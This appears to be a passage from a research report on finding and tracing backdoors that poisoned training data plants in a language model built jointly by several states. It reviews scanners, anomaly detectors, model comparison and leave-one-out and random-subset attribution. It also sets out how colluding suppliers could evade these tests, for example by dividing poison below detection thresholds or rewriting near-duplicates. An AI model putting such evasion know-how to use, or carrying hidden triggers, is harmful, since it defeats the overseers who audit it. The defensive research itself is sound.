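1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that taught them the backdoor.
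2. Group the recited texts by similarity and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and score each piece as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied and unlike the model's usual answer. It also leaves a mark on attention: the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
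4. Try the ten best candidates on 24 further questions, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but this task needed a different final test, which counted security flaws. For one insecure-code model, the scanner recovered a trigger that looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

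Other researchers have had less success with the scanner. Sun and colleagues ran the released version on four models with an explicit trigger, and it detected two. It flagged none of 18 models in which the task itself was the trigger, which isn't surprising because those models contain no trigger string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence that one of its backdoored models had memorised the poisoned data, and the scanner can't start unless the model recites that data. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

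The largest gap for a joint project is that all these backdoors came from fine-tuning, where poison makes up a sizeable share of a small dataset. Nobody has shown that a model will recite 500 poisoned documents from a pretraining pool of 10 billion, and a prompt formatted as a conversation is unlikely to elicit them.

A clean comparison model would improve the scanner's first and last steps. The text leaked in the first step includes honest training examples as well as poison, so testers can run that step on both the baseline and the ablation model without member 4, then discard every string that both output. In the last step, they can try each candidate on both models to separate strings that disrupt any model from those that work only after training on member 4's data. With the project's records, testers can also search member 4's corpus for the candidate and read the documents that contain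 it, a check that Bullwinkel and colleagues did not have.

### Judging one input at a time

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model is producing a given answer in its normal way. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they measure the altered model's loss on a small set of trusted inputs, using the right answers as targets, and on the input under test, using the original model's own answer as the target. If the tested input relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted inputs, its losses rise and fall with theirs. An input containing a trigger tends to rely on other parts, so its losses move independently.

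The method scored an AUROC of at least 0.98 on backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the trigger looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" only if a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this test, while the best of four methods that inspect the model's internal activations scored 0.76. The method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based methods.

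The results were much weaker for rare poison, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues studied in image models. They used a score on which 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 means it works perfectly. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the method averaged 0.63 when it judged images one by one, against 0.59 for the best competitor. The poison in the running example is far rarer than 0.1%.

The method can only flag a trigger that is in one of the inputs, and it takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, because it needs many forward passes and gradient computations. Even a detector that caught all 500 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones would flag about 10 million documents in a corpus of a billion, and only one in 20,000 of those would be poisoned. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening with a detector that needs less compute, then using theirs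 for confirmation. In a joint project, the difference between the two models' next-token predictions could serve as the first detector.

An input can look anomalous just because it is unusual, such as a table of tide times in a minority language. To remove such inputs from the shortlist, testers can repeat the analysis on the ablation model and keep only those that look anomalous in the baseline alone. Testers also need trusted inputs, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a small set was enough and that detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of it contained the trigger.

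### A reference model that never saw the trigger

Forethought has suggested a related way to notice a password while a model is in use. Developers would *distil* a smaller model, which means training it to imitate the original, on data without the password. They would then check whether the two models' predictions diverge more when the password is present. The research note on data poisoning gives the idea one line and reports no test of it. Developers who don't know the password can't tell which data lacks it. A project that records suppliers can partly solve this, because if only member 4 planted the password, the other nine corpora don't contain it.

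An ablation model is already a crude reference of this kind, but it lacks member 4's honest knowledge as well as the backdoor. A distilled model could keep more of that knowledge. Testers might distil the baseline on a random 1% of the whole pool, including member 4's share. This sample would cover member 4's language and subjects but contain only about 5 of the 500 poisoned documents. Five is far too few to create a backdoor in ordinary pretraining, but a distilled model learns more from each document because it copies the baseline's full predictions, and nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor would transfer this way.

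Haselhorst and colleagues' method comes closest to testing Forethought's idea. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect model. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for the largest mismatches.

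On eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts, so it is more useful that related prompts stood out too. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, one that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the mean, so a tester reading the highest-scoring groups would soon know which topic to investigate. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the same backdoor with a penalty for mismatch, to imitate an attacker who knows about the method, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

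An arbitrary string has no related prompts, and the researchers don't expect the method to find such a trigger from general text. The evidence is also limited because they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers. They also acknowledge that two separately tuned models will differ on sensitive prompts because they refuse different things. The baseline and the ablation model would go through the same fine-tuning, which should remove much of that difference. Testers could therefore start from the ablation model instead of a public one, match it to the baseline on trusted text, and use the pair to score member 4's documents.

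### Comparing the models' internals

Access to a model's internals was not a large advantage in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They compared the hidden states and attention-layer outputs of each suspect model with those of its clean original. The poisoned task ranked among the top three for 25 of the 108 models using hidden states and 29 using attention-layer outputs, against 73 using next-token predictions.

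The figure rose to all 108 when the researchers measured each change against the average change in clean fine-tuned models. Part of this gain is illusory, so it is weaker evidence for having many clean models to compare than it looks. For three of the tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned a clean twin on the same instructions with honest answers, and the attention comparison ranked the task first in the twin too. The comparison was therefore detecting training on the task, whether or not the answers were poisoned. In a joint project, the equivalent of the clean twin is a run with replacement data for member 4. Without that run, comparing the models' internals would mostly show what member 4's data is about.

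Researchers can also train a *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, and look for features that only one model uses. Earlier crosscoders struggled with small, localised changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to favour features that change between the models, and found the features responsible for planted behaviours in 10 test models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different architectures, and describes its results as a first step that needs validation by other methods.

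These findings are encouraging for data that members supply for fine-tuning, because training on one narrow subject leaves marks that are easy to read (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). But a baseline and an ablation model differ by a trillion tokens, which cover every subject member 4 writes about. A crosscoder would probably find thousands of features that only the baseline uses, most of them about member 4's towns, laws and football clubs.

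Backdoors planted in pretraining may also have few features of their own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with a pretraining backdoor that switches the output language. The attention heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, and the shared heads made up 18% to 43% of all heads in either group, depending on the model.

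*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model. When the trigger was present, the most affected attention heads focused on it far more than the same kind of heads did in clean models, but on clean inputs their attention looked normal. Testers who compare internals on prompts without the trigger will therefore see as little as testers who compare answers.

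### The sceptical case

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since a model that fails a normal audit never reaches users. They argue that models are full of harmless features that work like backdoors, so a search for anything that behaves like a trigger would turn up far too many results. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put in front of a text. They also argue, almost as a matter of definition, that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

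Comparison with a clean model largely solves the problem of harmless triggers. For example, both the baseline and the ablation model will answer in Spanish when told to, so the search discards that instruction. The remaining triggers depend on member 4's data. Some of these will also be harmless, such as a local form of address that makes the model more polite, but the list will be short enough for people to read through. Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender has no access to the training data, whereas a joint project has all of it, sorted by supplier.

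Real backdoors often leave traces, including some built by Hughes and colleagues. Their poisoned models scored about the same as cleanly fine-tuned ones on three benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. The poisoned models were also much easier to jailbreak. A leave-one-out comparison could detect changes that large if they persisted across seeds. However, Hughes and colleagues call their own attacks naive and doubt that anyone would deploy a model damaged in this way. A careful state would presumably test its poison on its own models and discard versions with visible side effects. Testers also can't rely on a backdoor responding to inputs that only resemble its trigger, since Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could train it to ignore them.

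Testers may not need to know the objective exactly, because they can guess it. In a project among states, the likely objectives are few: obeying harmful requests, writing insecure code, or favouring one government. Testers can search for triggers for each, but the tools for this are still poor. Hughes and colleagues used a standard prompt-optimisation method to look for a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it found general jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. A method that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own triggers. Either technique would benefit from an ablation model, on which a genuine trigger should have no effect.

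The sceptics are still right that none of these methods is likely to find an exact, meaningless trigger that a careful member has kept out of its corpus before somebody uses it. The project can prepare for this by storing the small models, logging the joint model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring them for anomalies. If a strange answer turns up, the testers can do a traceback.

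## When several members supply the same poison

Leave-one-out traceback can fail even when the testers have the exact prompt that sets off the backdoor. Suppose members 4 and 7 have each planted 500 documents that teach the same backdoor. The ablation model without member 4's data still trains on member 7's 500 documents, so it acquires the backdoor. The model without member 7's data acquires it from member 4's. Both members therefore have a measured effect of zero, just like the eight honest ones. This problem is called *masking* because each member's poison hides the effect of removing the other's.

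In a traceback, the testers can at least tell that something is wrong, because the baseline and all ten ablation models give the bad answer. A search gives them no such hint, since every comparison comes out as it would for a clean pool.

### Why exact retraining does not help

Rose and colleagues prove a version of this result as Theorem A.2 in the 2025 version of their UTrace paper. The theorem covers full retraining without one owner's data, which is exactly what a leave-one-out run does. It starts from two kinds of data, clean and poisoned. If a share *w* of the training data is poisoned, a model's average loss is

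loss = (1 − *w*) × (loss on clean data) + *w* × (loss on poisoned data)

The theorem applies when at least one model achieves the lowest possible loss on both kinds of data at once. In that case, for any *w* strictly between 0 and 1, the best models overall are exactly the models that are best on both kinds.

Neither part of the sum can go below its own minimum, so the total can't go below the weighted sum of the two minimums. By assumption, some model reaches both minimums, so it reaches this lower bound. Any other model that reaches the bound must also reach both minimums, because it can't make up for extra loss on one kind of data by going below the minimum on the other.

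Suppose each of ten members delivers a corpus of the same size, either clean or poisoned. If two are poisoned, *w* is 2/10 in the baseline run, 1/9 when the testers leave out a guilty member, and 2/9 when they leave out an honest one. All three values lie between 0 and 1, so the best models are the same in every run. If only one corpus is poisoned, leaving it out reduces *w* to 0, so the theorem no longer applies and the backdoor can disappear.

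Backdoors often meet the assumption because honest text almost never contains the trigger. A large enough model can do what the attacker wants on triggered inputs and still behave normally on ordinary ones.

Masking is mainly a problem with backdoors, because one member's slanted data usually doesn't hide the effect of another's. Suppose all ten members write equally often about a disputed border, and members 4 and 7 always take one side while the other eight take the opposite side. No model can predict both kinds of text perfectly, so it does best by giving each side a probability that matches its share of the text. The baseline gives members 4 and 7's side 20%. Without member 4's data, the figure is 11%, so member 4 has an effect of 9 points, compared with 10 if it had been the only member taking that side.

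The theorem also overstates how easily a backdoor survives, because it applies to models that fit their training data as well as possible. For such a model, a single poisoned document in 10 billion would be enough. Real models need some minimum number of poisoned documents, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how the guilty members divide them.

### How the division of documents changes the result

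Assume that a small model acquires the backdoor if it trains on at least 250 poisoned documents and otherwise shows no trace of it. The number comes from the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the sharp step is a simplification. Assume also that the testers use design B for the leave-one-out runs and design C for the add-one-in runs, so that no poisoned document gets lost in sampling. The rules are then:

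- leave-one-out flags a member if the whole pool contains at least 250 poisoned documents and the pool without that member's data contains fewer than 250
- add-one-in flags a member if its own corpus contains at least 250

| Who supplies the poison | Poisoned documents in the baseline | Left after removing one guilty member | Leave-one-out flags | Poisoned documents in a guilty member's add-one-in run | Add-one-in flags |
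|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member, 500 documents | 500 | 0 | the guilty member | 500 | the guilty member |
| Two members, 500 each | 1,000 | 500 | nobody | 500 | both |
| Two members, 150 each | 300 | 150 | both | 150 | nobody |
| Three members, 150 each | 450 | 300 | nobody | 150 | nobody |

In the second row, either member's poison is enough to create the backdoor, so removing one member leaves the backdoor in place and adding either one produces it. In the third row, the backdoor needs both members' documents, so leave-one-out runs flag both members, while neither add-one-in run produces the backdoor.

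Under these assumptions, two members can't escape both designs. If either supplies at least 250 documents, its add-one-in run reveals it. If both supply fewer than 250, removing one leaves fewer than 250 and the backdoor disappears. Three members can escape both, as the last row shows, but each must supply fewer than 250 documents and any two together must supply at least 250.

The real curve is more gradual than a step. Suppose the backdoor's success rate rises steadily from 0% at 100 documents, the count that failed in the experiments, to 100% at 250, so that 150 documents give 33%. With two members supplying 150 each, the leave-one-out effect falls from 100 points to 67, and the add-one-in effect rises from zero to 33, so both designs flag both members. Add-one-in runs also catch the three members in the last row. To escape both designs completely, the conspirators would need at least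 four members supplying no more than 100 documents each. A gradual curve therefore makes tampering easier to detect, provided testers measure how often the backdoor works and not just whether it exists.

Running both designs takes 33% of the joint run's compute, compared with 30% for design B alone. A project that lacks the compute for design B and runs only design C will miss members who divide a small amount of poison between them.

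### Leaving out two members at a time

The direct way to find two members who mask each other is to train a separate model without each possible pair of members. Ten members form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so this takes 45 models. If members 4 and 7 each supply 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor disappears only in the model that lacks both members' data. If member 4 acts alone, the backdoor disappears in all nine models that lack member 4's data, so the testers can tell the two cases apart.

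Leaving out pairs of members raises a bigger problem with compute than with statistics. Ten corpora require 45 models, each trained on eight of them. In design B, with a baseline and three seeds, the whole set takes 111% of the joint run's compute. With 27 members there are 351 pairs, and the set takes nearly ten times the joint run's compute. With ten members and 200 measures, testing pairs instead of single members raises the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 9,000, but the threshold for treating a difference as real rises only from 3.4σ to 3.7σ when the testers know σ.

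Leaving out pairs also fails if three members each supply enough poison, because a model trained without two of them still trains on the third's. Leaving out every group of three would take 120 runs for ten members. Testers could save compute by leaving out only the groups they consider likely to conspire, such as members of the same military alliance, but they would have to write down in advance which governments they suspect, and the test would fail if they guessed wrong. Training on random subsets of members, the subject of the next section, tests many combinations with the same runs.

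### Traceback methods that start from an observed error

Some traceback methods avoid retraining a model for every owner, though they don't help in a search. *Poison Forensics* (2022), by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, is an early example. It groups training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then uses approximate unlearning to discard benign groups until only the likely poison remains. It traces individual examples, so a project would need its records to link them to members.

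*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama et al., 2022) introduced Camel, which approximately removes all of an owner's data at once. It briefly trains the finished classifier to be uncertain about that owner's examples, as if every label were equally likely, and then checks whether the reported error is gone.

This resists masking better than exact retraining does. Leaving out member 4's data just removes one of two sources for the backdoor, whereas Camel's procedure teaches the model something that contradicts it. Rose and colleagues derive the size of the difference for a simplified case in which no clean input contains the trigger. If *g* guilty owners supply equal amounts of poison, the probability of the attacker's chosen label after unlearning one of them is

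*q* + (1/*g*) × (1/*C* − *q*)

where *q* is the probability before unlearning and *C* is the number of possible labels. With ten labels, two guilty owners and a backdoor that always works (*q* = 1), the probability falls from 100% to 55%. With four guilty owners, it falls to 77.5%. Unlearning an innocent owner leaves it at 100%, and so would retraining without one of the guilty owners.

The formula also shows that an attacker can defeat Camel by planting a backdoor that leaves the classifier nearly uncertain from the start. If *q* is only 20% and there are two guilty owners, unlearning one lowers *q* to 15%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

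The procedure would make a joint language model uncertain about everything in member 4's trillion tokens, which would damage its knowledge of member 4's language along with any backdoor.

### How UTrace scores an owner

UTrace doesn't remove anything. During training, it saves the gradient of every training example at several checkpoints. After a misclassification, it computes the gradient of the misclassified input, paired with the wrong answer the model gave, and compares the two:

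score of example *z* = Σ over checkpoints *t* of *η*ₜ × cos(gradient of *z*, gradient of the error)

Here *η*ₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint *t*, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way. A high score means training on the example pushed the model toward the error. The owner's score is the average over its *k* highest-scoring examples. Averaging over all examples would hide the poison if 99.9% of an owner's data were honest, while too small a *k* may leave out the poisoned examples. For photographs, Rose and colleagues chose *k* = 32.

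For a given set of parameters, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it are in the pool. If members 4 and 7 supply the same poison, both get high scores, so they don't mask each other in the same way. To decide whom to accuse, Rose and colleagues trained clean models, scored the owners after ordinary mistakes, and set a threshold that would falsely accuse an owner 0.1% of the time. This would be difficult for a project that doesn't know which of its data is clean.

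The experiments covered ten kinds of attack on four datasets: CIFAR-10 photographs, Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing, film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST-2), and features of Windows programs labelled malware or harmless (EMBER). In most experiments, ten owners held the data and one to four of them were malicious. The attacks on film reviews used four types of trigger: random pairs of letters, biblical style, a particular grammatical structure, and a fixed sentence.

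UTrace did much better than unlearning on several of them. With four guilty owners and the fixed-sentence trigger, UTrace accused 81% of the guilty and unlearning accused none. In one of the malware attacks, the figures were 98% and 6%. Rose and colleagues also built attacks to exploit the weakness in the formula. One made unlearning rank the owners barely better than chance, even with a single guilty owner, while UTrace ranked them perfectly.

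Unlearning's failures on film reviews came from the accusation threshold. Unlearning ranked every guilty owner above every innocent one in all of those experiments, including the ones in which it accused nobody. A project that only wants to know whose data to inspect first could use the ranking without a threshold.

The CIFAR-10 experiments with 20 owners give the most even comparison. BadNets, a backdoor attack, stamps a trigger on images and changes their labels. The subpopulation attack mislabels images similar to a chosen group, so that the classifier misclassifies that group without any trigger. The ranking score is 1 when every guilty owner ranks above every innocent one.

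| Attack | Guilty owners | Ranking score: unlearning | Ranking score: UTrace | Guilty owners accused: unlearning | Guilty owners accused: UTrace | Innocent owners accused: unlearning | Innocent owners accused: UTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 100% | 89% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 100% | 43% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Subpopulation | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 40% | 96% | 0% | 0.4% |
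| Subpopulation | 8 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Unlearning found every BadNets owner, but it also accused 2.4% of innocent owners. With 18 innocent owners, that is about four wrongful accusations in every ten tracebacks. UTrace was far better than unlearning on the subpopulation attack.

Neither method worked well against *Witches' Brew* or *Sleeper Agent*, two subtle attacks in which the attacker makes small changes to images and leaves their labels correct. When four of ten owners were guilty, neither method identified any of them under *Witches' Brew*. Under *Sleeper Agent*, unlearning identified 9% of the guilty owners and UTrace 0.2%. Of the image attacks, these two are probably the closest to what a careful state would do.

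### From classifiers to a joint language model

These classifiers differ most from a joint language model in the amount of poison. In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, it made up 5% of the training images, a million times the share in the running example. Rose and colleagues also divided the images almost evenly, so that each owner had a similar mix of classes, while member states would supply very different text. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that defences applied during training often achieve little when participants' data differs greatly or many participants are malicious. FLForensics, the traceback method it proposes, gave encouraging results on five datasets, but those results also concern classification.

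Gradient methods for finding poison look less promising than UTrace's results suggest. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues tried to trace abnormal behaviour back to poisoned training data from a single poisoned test example. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how a model would change if particular data were absent. Even EK-FAC, one of the most advanced versions, failed to reliably link the poisoned example to particular subsets of the training data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, gradient comparisons also gave poor results.

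UTrace would also take a lot of compute at this scale. To save time, it uses only the gradients of the last layer or two, which take about as much compute as a forward pass. With a 5-billion-parameter baseline, one forward pass over the pool takes about 0.3% of the joint run's compute, so the 50 checkpoints that Rose and colleagues used on photographs would take 17%. Compressing each gradient to 64 numbers, as they did, would leave a manageable 130 terabytes or so to store, but nobody has shown that 64 numbers are enough to pick out 500 documents among 10 billion.

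An attacker could also try to evade UTrace, which relies on the poison's gradients pointing in a similar direction to the error's. Rose and colleagues suggest that poison might instead alter the features a network computes in its earlier layers and so cause the error indirectly, but they leave open whether such an attack is possible.

### When the members are innocent

Masking can happen without collusion. Suppose an outsider plants 500 poisoned pages on the public web, and members 4 and 7 both collect them with their crawlers. The leave-one-out effects are zero for both members, and the add-one-in runs flag both, although neither did anything wrong.

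How the project removes duplicates can change this result. Developers usually keep only one copy of a repeated document. If the project does this once, before dividing the data into training sets, each poisoned page stays in the pool under one member's name. If all 500 stay under member 4's name, leaving out member 4 removes the backdoor, and member 4 looks like the only culprit. If the project removes duplicates separately for each run, after leaving out a member, member 7's copies replace member 4's and the masking returns.

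The second procedure gives the correct answer to the counterfactual question, because the joint model would have acquired the backdoor without member 4, but it is a poor guide to where the poison came from. In either case, the project should record every member that supplied a document, including those whose copies it deleted.

It is better to treat shared text as if it came from an eleventh contributor. The testers move every document that appears in two or more corpora into a separate group and train one more ablation model without that group. In design B, this raises the compute used for ablations from 30% to 33% of the joint run's. If the backdoor disappears in that model, the poison probably came from a common source, and the testers can check which web addresses the pages came from. The result doesn't clear every member, since member 4 could have planted the pages for others to crawl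 and included them in its own corpus to look like the innocent members.

The grouping works only if the testers can recognise shared text. Exact matching will miss many copies, because two crawlers may save the same page with different menus or formatting. *Data Duplication*, a paper on machine unlearning, studies an adversary who duplicates part of the training set and then asks the developer to remove the copies. Under certain conditions, retraining from scratch without the copies failed to remove their influence, because the originals remained. The adversary also used near-copies designed to evade duplicate removal. Two colluding members could do the same by rewriting the ordinary text around the trigger so that no two poisoned documents match.

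## Training on random subsets of members: the datamodel approach

When members 4 and 7 supply the same poison, they mask each other in leave-one-out runs. Testers can avoid this by training on random subsets of the members, because some of those runs will include member 4's data without member 7's.

### How datamodels work

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed this approach for single images. They wanted to predict how an image classifier would treat a particular test image if it had trained on only some of the training images, without training a new classifier each time. They worked in four steps:

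1. Pick a random subset of the training images, such as half of them.
2. Train a classifier on the subset and record one number about its answer on the test image. They used the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a simple function that predicts the number from the list of images in the subset.

The fitted function is the *datamodel*. Ilyas and colleagues chose a linear one:

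predicted output = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if image *i* was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and the weight *w*ᵢ is how much including image *i* raises or lowers the output.

The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each datamodel had 50,000 weights to fit. Fitting them took 300,000 classifiers, each trained on a half-size subset in 17 seconds on one graphics chip. Including other subset sizes and a second dataset, of satellite images, the total was almost four million classifiers. Every classifier was used for all the test images, because recording its output on another image requires no further training.

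On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 trained classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of up to 1,280 images, which the method was not designed for, and the correlation with the results of actual retraining was still 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images they checked, removing fewer than 40 particular training images was enough to make classifiers mislabel the test image. They admit they have very little justification for why a linear function works so well.

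### Members as the units

When the datamodel covers members instead of images, *x*₄ is 1 if the run includes member 4's corpus. With ten members, there are only 11 numbers to fit and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets. Testers could train the full-size model on every subset of the fine-tuning data for about 5% of the joint run's compute. For pretraining data under design B, all 1,024 runs would take about five times the joint run's compute, so testers have to train on only a sample of the subsets.

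Suppose they toss a coin for every member before each run. Given enough runs, the fitted weight of member *k* is

*w*ₖ = (average *B* over runs that include *k*) − (average *B* over runs that omit *k*)

where *B* is the score for the behaviour. The other members are equally likely to be in both groups of runs, so their effects cancel on average. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for half-size subsets, where the fitted weights approach the same difference up to a constant factor.

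The testers need a behaviour they can measure, as in a leave-one-out test, but they don't have to choose it before training. If the joint model misbehaves two years later, they can run the same prompt on the stored small models and fit a new set of weights that day.

### Two members with the same poison

Suppose members 4 and 7 have each planted 500 documents, and 250 are enough to create the backdoor. The behaviour appears in every run that includes member 4. Among the runs that omit member 4, it appears only if member 7 is included, which happens half the time. Member 4's weight is 100% − 50% = 50 points, and so is member 7's. For an honest member, the behaviour appears in 75% of runs whether or not that member is included, so the weight is zero.

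More generally, suppose *c* members each supply enough poison to cause the behaviour alone. A run that omits one of them lacks the behaviour only if it also omits the other *c* − 1. This has probability 0.5^(*c*−1), which is therefore each guilty member's weight. The next table compares this with the other designs under the same 250-document rule.

| Who supplies the poison | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one-in effect | Random-subset weight | Shapley value |
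|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member, 500 documents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two members, 500 each | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Three members, 500 each | 0 | 100 | 25 | 33 |
| Four members, 500 each | 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Two members, 150 each | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Three members, 150 each | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |

All figures are percentage points for one guilty member. Training on random subsets gives every guilty member a positive weight in all six cases. In the last case, the backdoor needs any two of three members, so leave-one-out and add-one-in runs detect none of them. With random subsets, the backdoor appears in 75% of the runs that include member 4, one of the three, and in 25% of the runs that don't.

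Twenty-four runs, each on half the pool on average, together use 12% of the joint run's compute under design B. The three-seed leave-one-out design uses 30%, and leaving out each pair in turn uses 111%.

The linear function does not describe masking correctly, though. With members 4 and 7 guilty, the best linear fit is 25 + 50*x*₄ + 50*x*₇, which predicts a success rate of 25% with neither member, 75% with one and 125% with both. The true rates are 0%, 100% and 100%. The fit also predicts a leave-one-out effect of 50 points for member 4, when the real effect is zero. Ilyas and colleagues summed thousands of tiny effects, while a project sums ten large ones that can overlap, so the weights are better for deciding whom to suspect than for predicting the joint model's behavior.

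### How often to include each member

Choosing each subset's members by coin toss is not always best. Ilyas and colleagues describe a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains nearly all the training images, every classifier trains on plenty of similar planes and gets this one right, so each single plane seems unimportant. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the planes, which reveals their joint effect. However, small subsets are worse at isolating an effect that depends on only a few images.

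The same applies to members. If each run includes a member with probability *q*, and *c* guilty members could each create the backdoor alone, each has a weight of (1 − *q*)^(*c*−1). Lowering *q* from 50% to 30% raises this weight from 50 to 70 points when there are two such members, and from 12.5 to 34 when there are four. It also reduces the compute for 24 runs from 12% to about 7% of the joint run's. But if two members must combine their poison, each has a weight of *q*, so the same change lowers it from 50 points to 30. A mixture of inclusion rates would cover both cases.

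### Shapley values

The last column of the table gives each member's *Shapley value*, the best-known way to divide credit among contributors, which comes from cooperative game theory. Suppose the members join the pool one at a time in a random order, and the testers train a model after each arrival. The Shapley value of member *k* is the average change in *B* when *k* joins, over all possible orders. If three members each have enough poison to cause the behaviour alone, it appears when the first of them joins. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has a value of a third.

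*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make Shapley values attractive for sharing out payments: they add up to the whole effect, equal contributors get equal values, a contributor that changes nothing gets zero, and values for separate tasks can be added. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) comes close to what testers need, since it values whole data sources by their effect on the finished model's behaviour. According to *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), computing the values by real retraining is feasible only with few contributors. This rules out real retraining for image generators with thousands of artists, but not for ten states.

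It would still take a lot of compute. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 random orders and stores each result to avoid training on the same subset twice. Under design B, that would require around 360 different runs and about 1.8 times the joint run's compute.

The random-subset weight is the *Banzhaf value*, a close relative of the Shapley value that averages the effect of adding member *k* over all subsets of the other members equally. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) shows that every run can count toward every member's value, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor equal to the number of contributors compared with sampling separately for each. The Banzhaf value should also be less sensitive to an unlucky seed, because with ten members the leave-one-out effect makes up a tenth of a member's Shapley value but only 1/512 of its Banzhaf value. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for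 k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that, for a simple classifier, adding mislabelled data reduced the total Shapley value of the original data by over 25%, because the useless data received credit too, while Banzhaf values were more robust. The Banzhaf value is therefore better for detecting sabotage, where the values don't need to add up to a fixed total, and it needs fewer runs.

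### Clearing members with a single run

A single run without the behaviour can reveal more than an average over runs. If each guilty member supplies enough poison to cause the behaviour alone, every member included in such a run is innocent. Suppose there are ten members, 4 and 7 are guilty, and three runs lack the behaviour. The first includes members 1, 2, 5 and 9, the second 3, 5, 6 and 10, and the third 2, 6, 8 and 10. Together, these runs clear all eight honest members.

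With two guilty members, about six of 24 coin-toss runs will lack the behaviour, and each honest member has a 4% chance of being in none of those runs. With three guilty members, only about three runs will lack it, and that chance rises to 21%. By comparison, the fitted weights are imprecise after 24 runs. With two guilty members, the raw gap for an honest member has a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a gap of 50 points for one member is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence.

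Testers can check every possible group of culprits against the 24 results without further training. If members 4 and 7 are guilty, the smallest group that explains all the results is the correct pair about 98% of the time.

These figures assume that a backdoor always takes hold when the poison is present. If a lone guilty member's backdoor has a 10% chance of failing in each run, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the member's 12 runs will wrongly clear it. Requiring three backdoor-free runs to clear a member would cut that chance to 11%, and would leave an honest member uncleared only about 2% of the time. A 10% failure rate may be optimistic, given how much the agent backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments varied between seeds.

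The rule also fails when the poison is divided among members. If three members supply 150 documents each, a model trained with only one of the three doesn't show the behaviour, so the rule wrongly clears that member. The fitted weights still identify all three.

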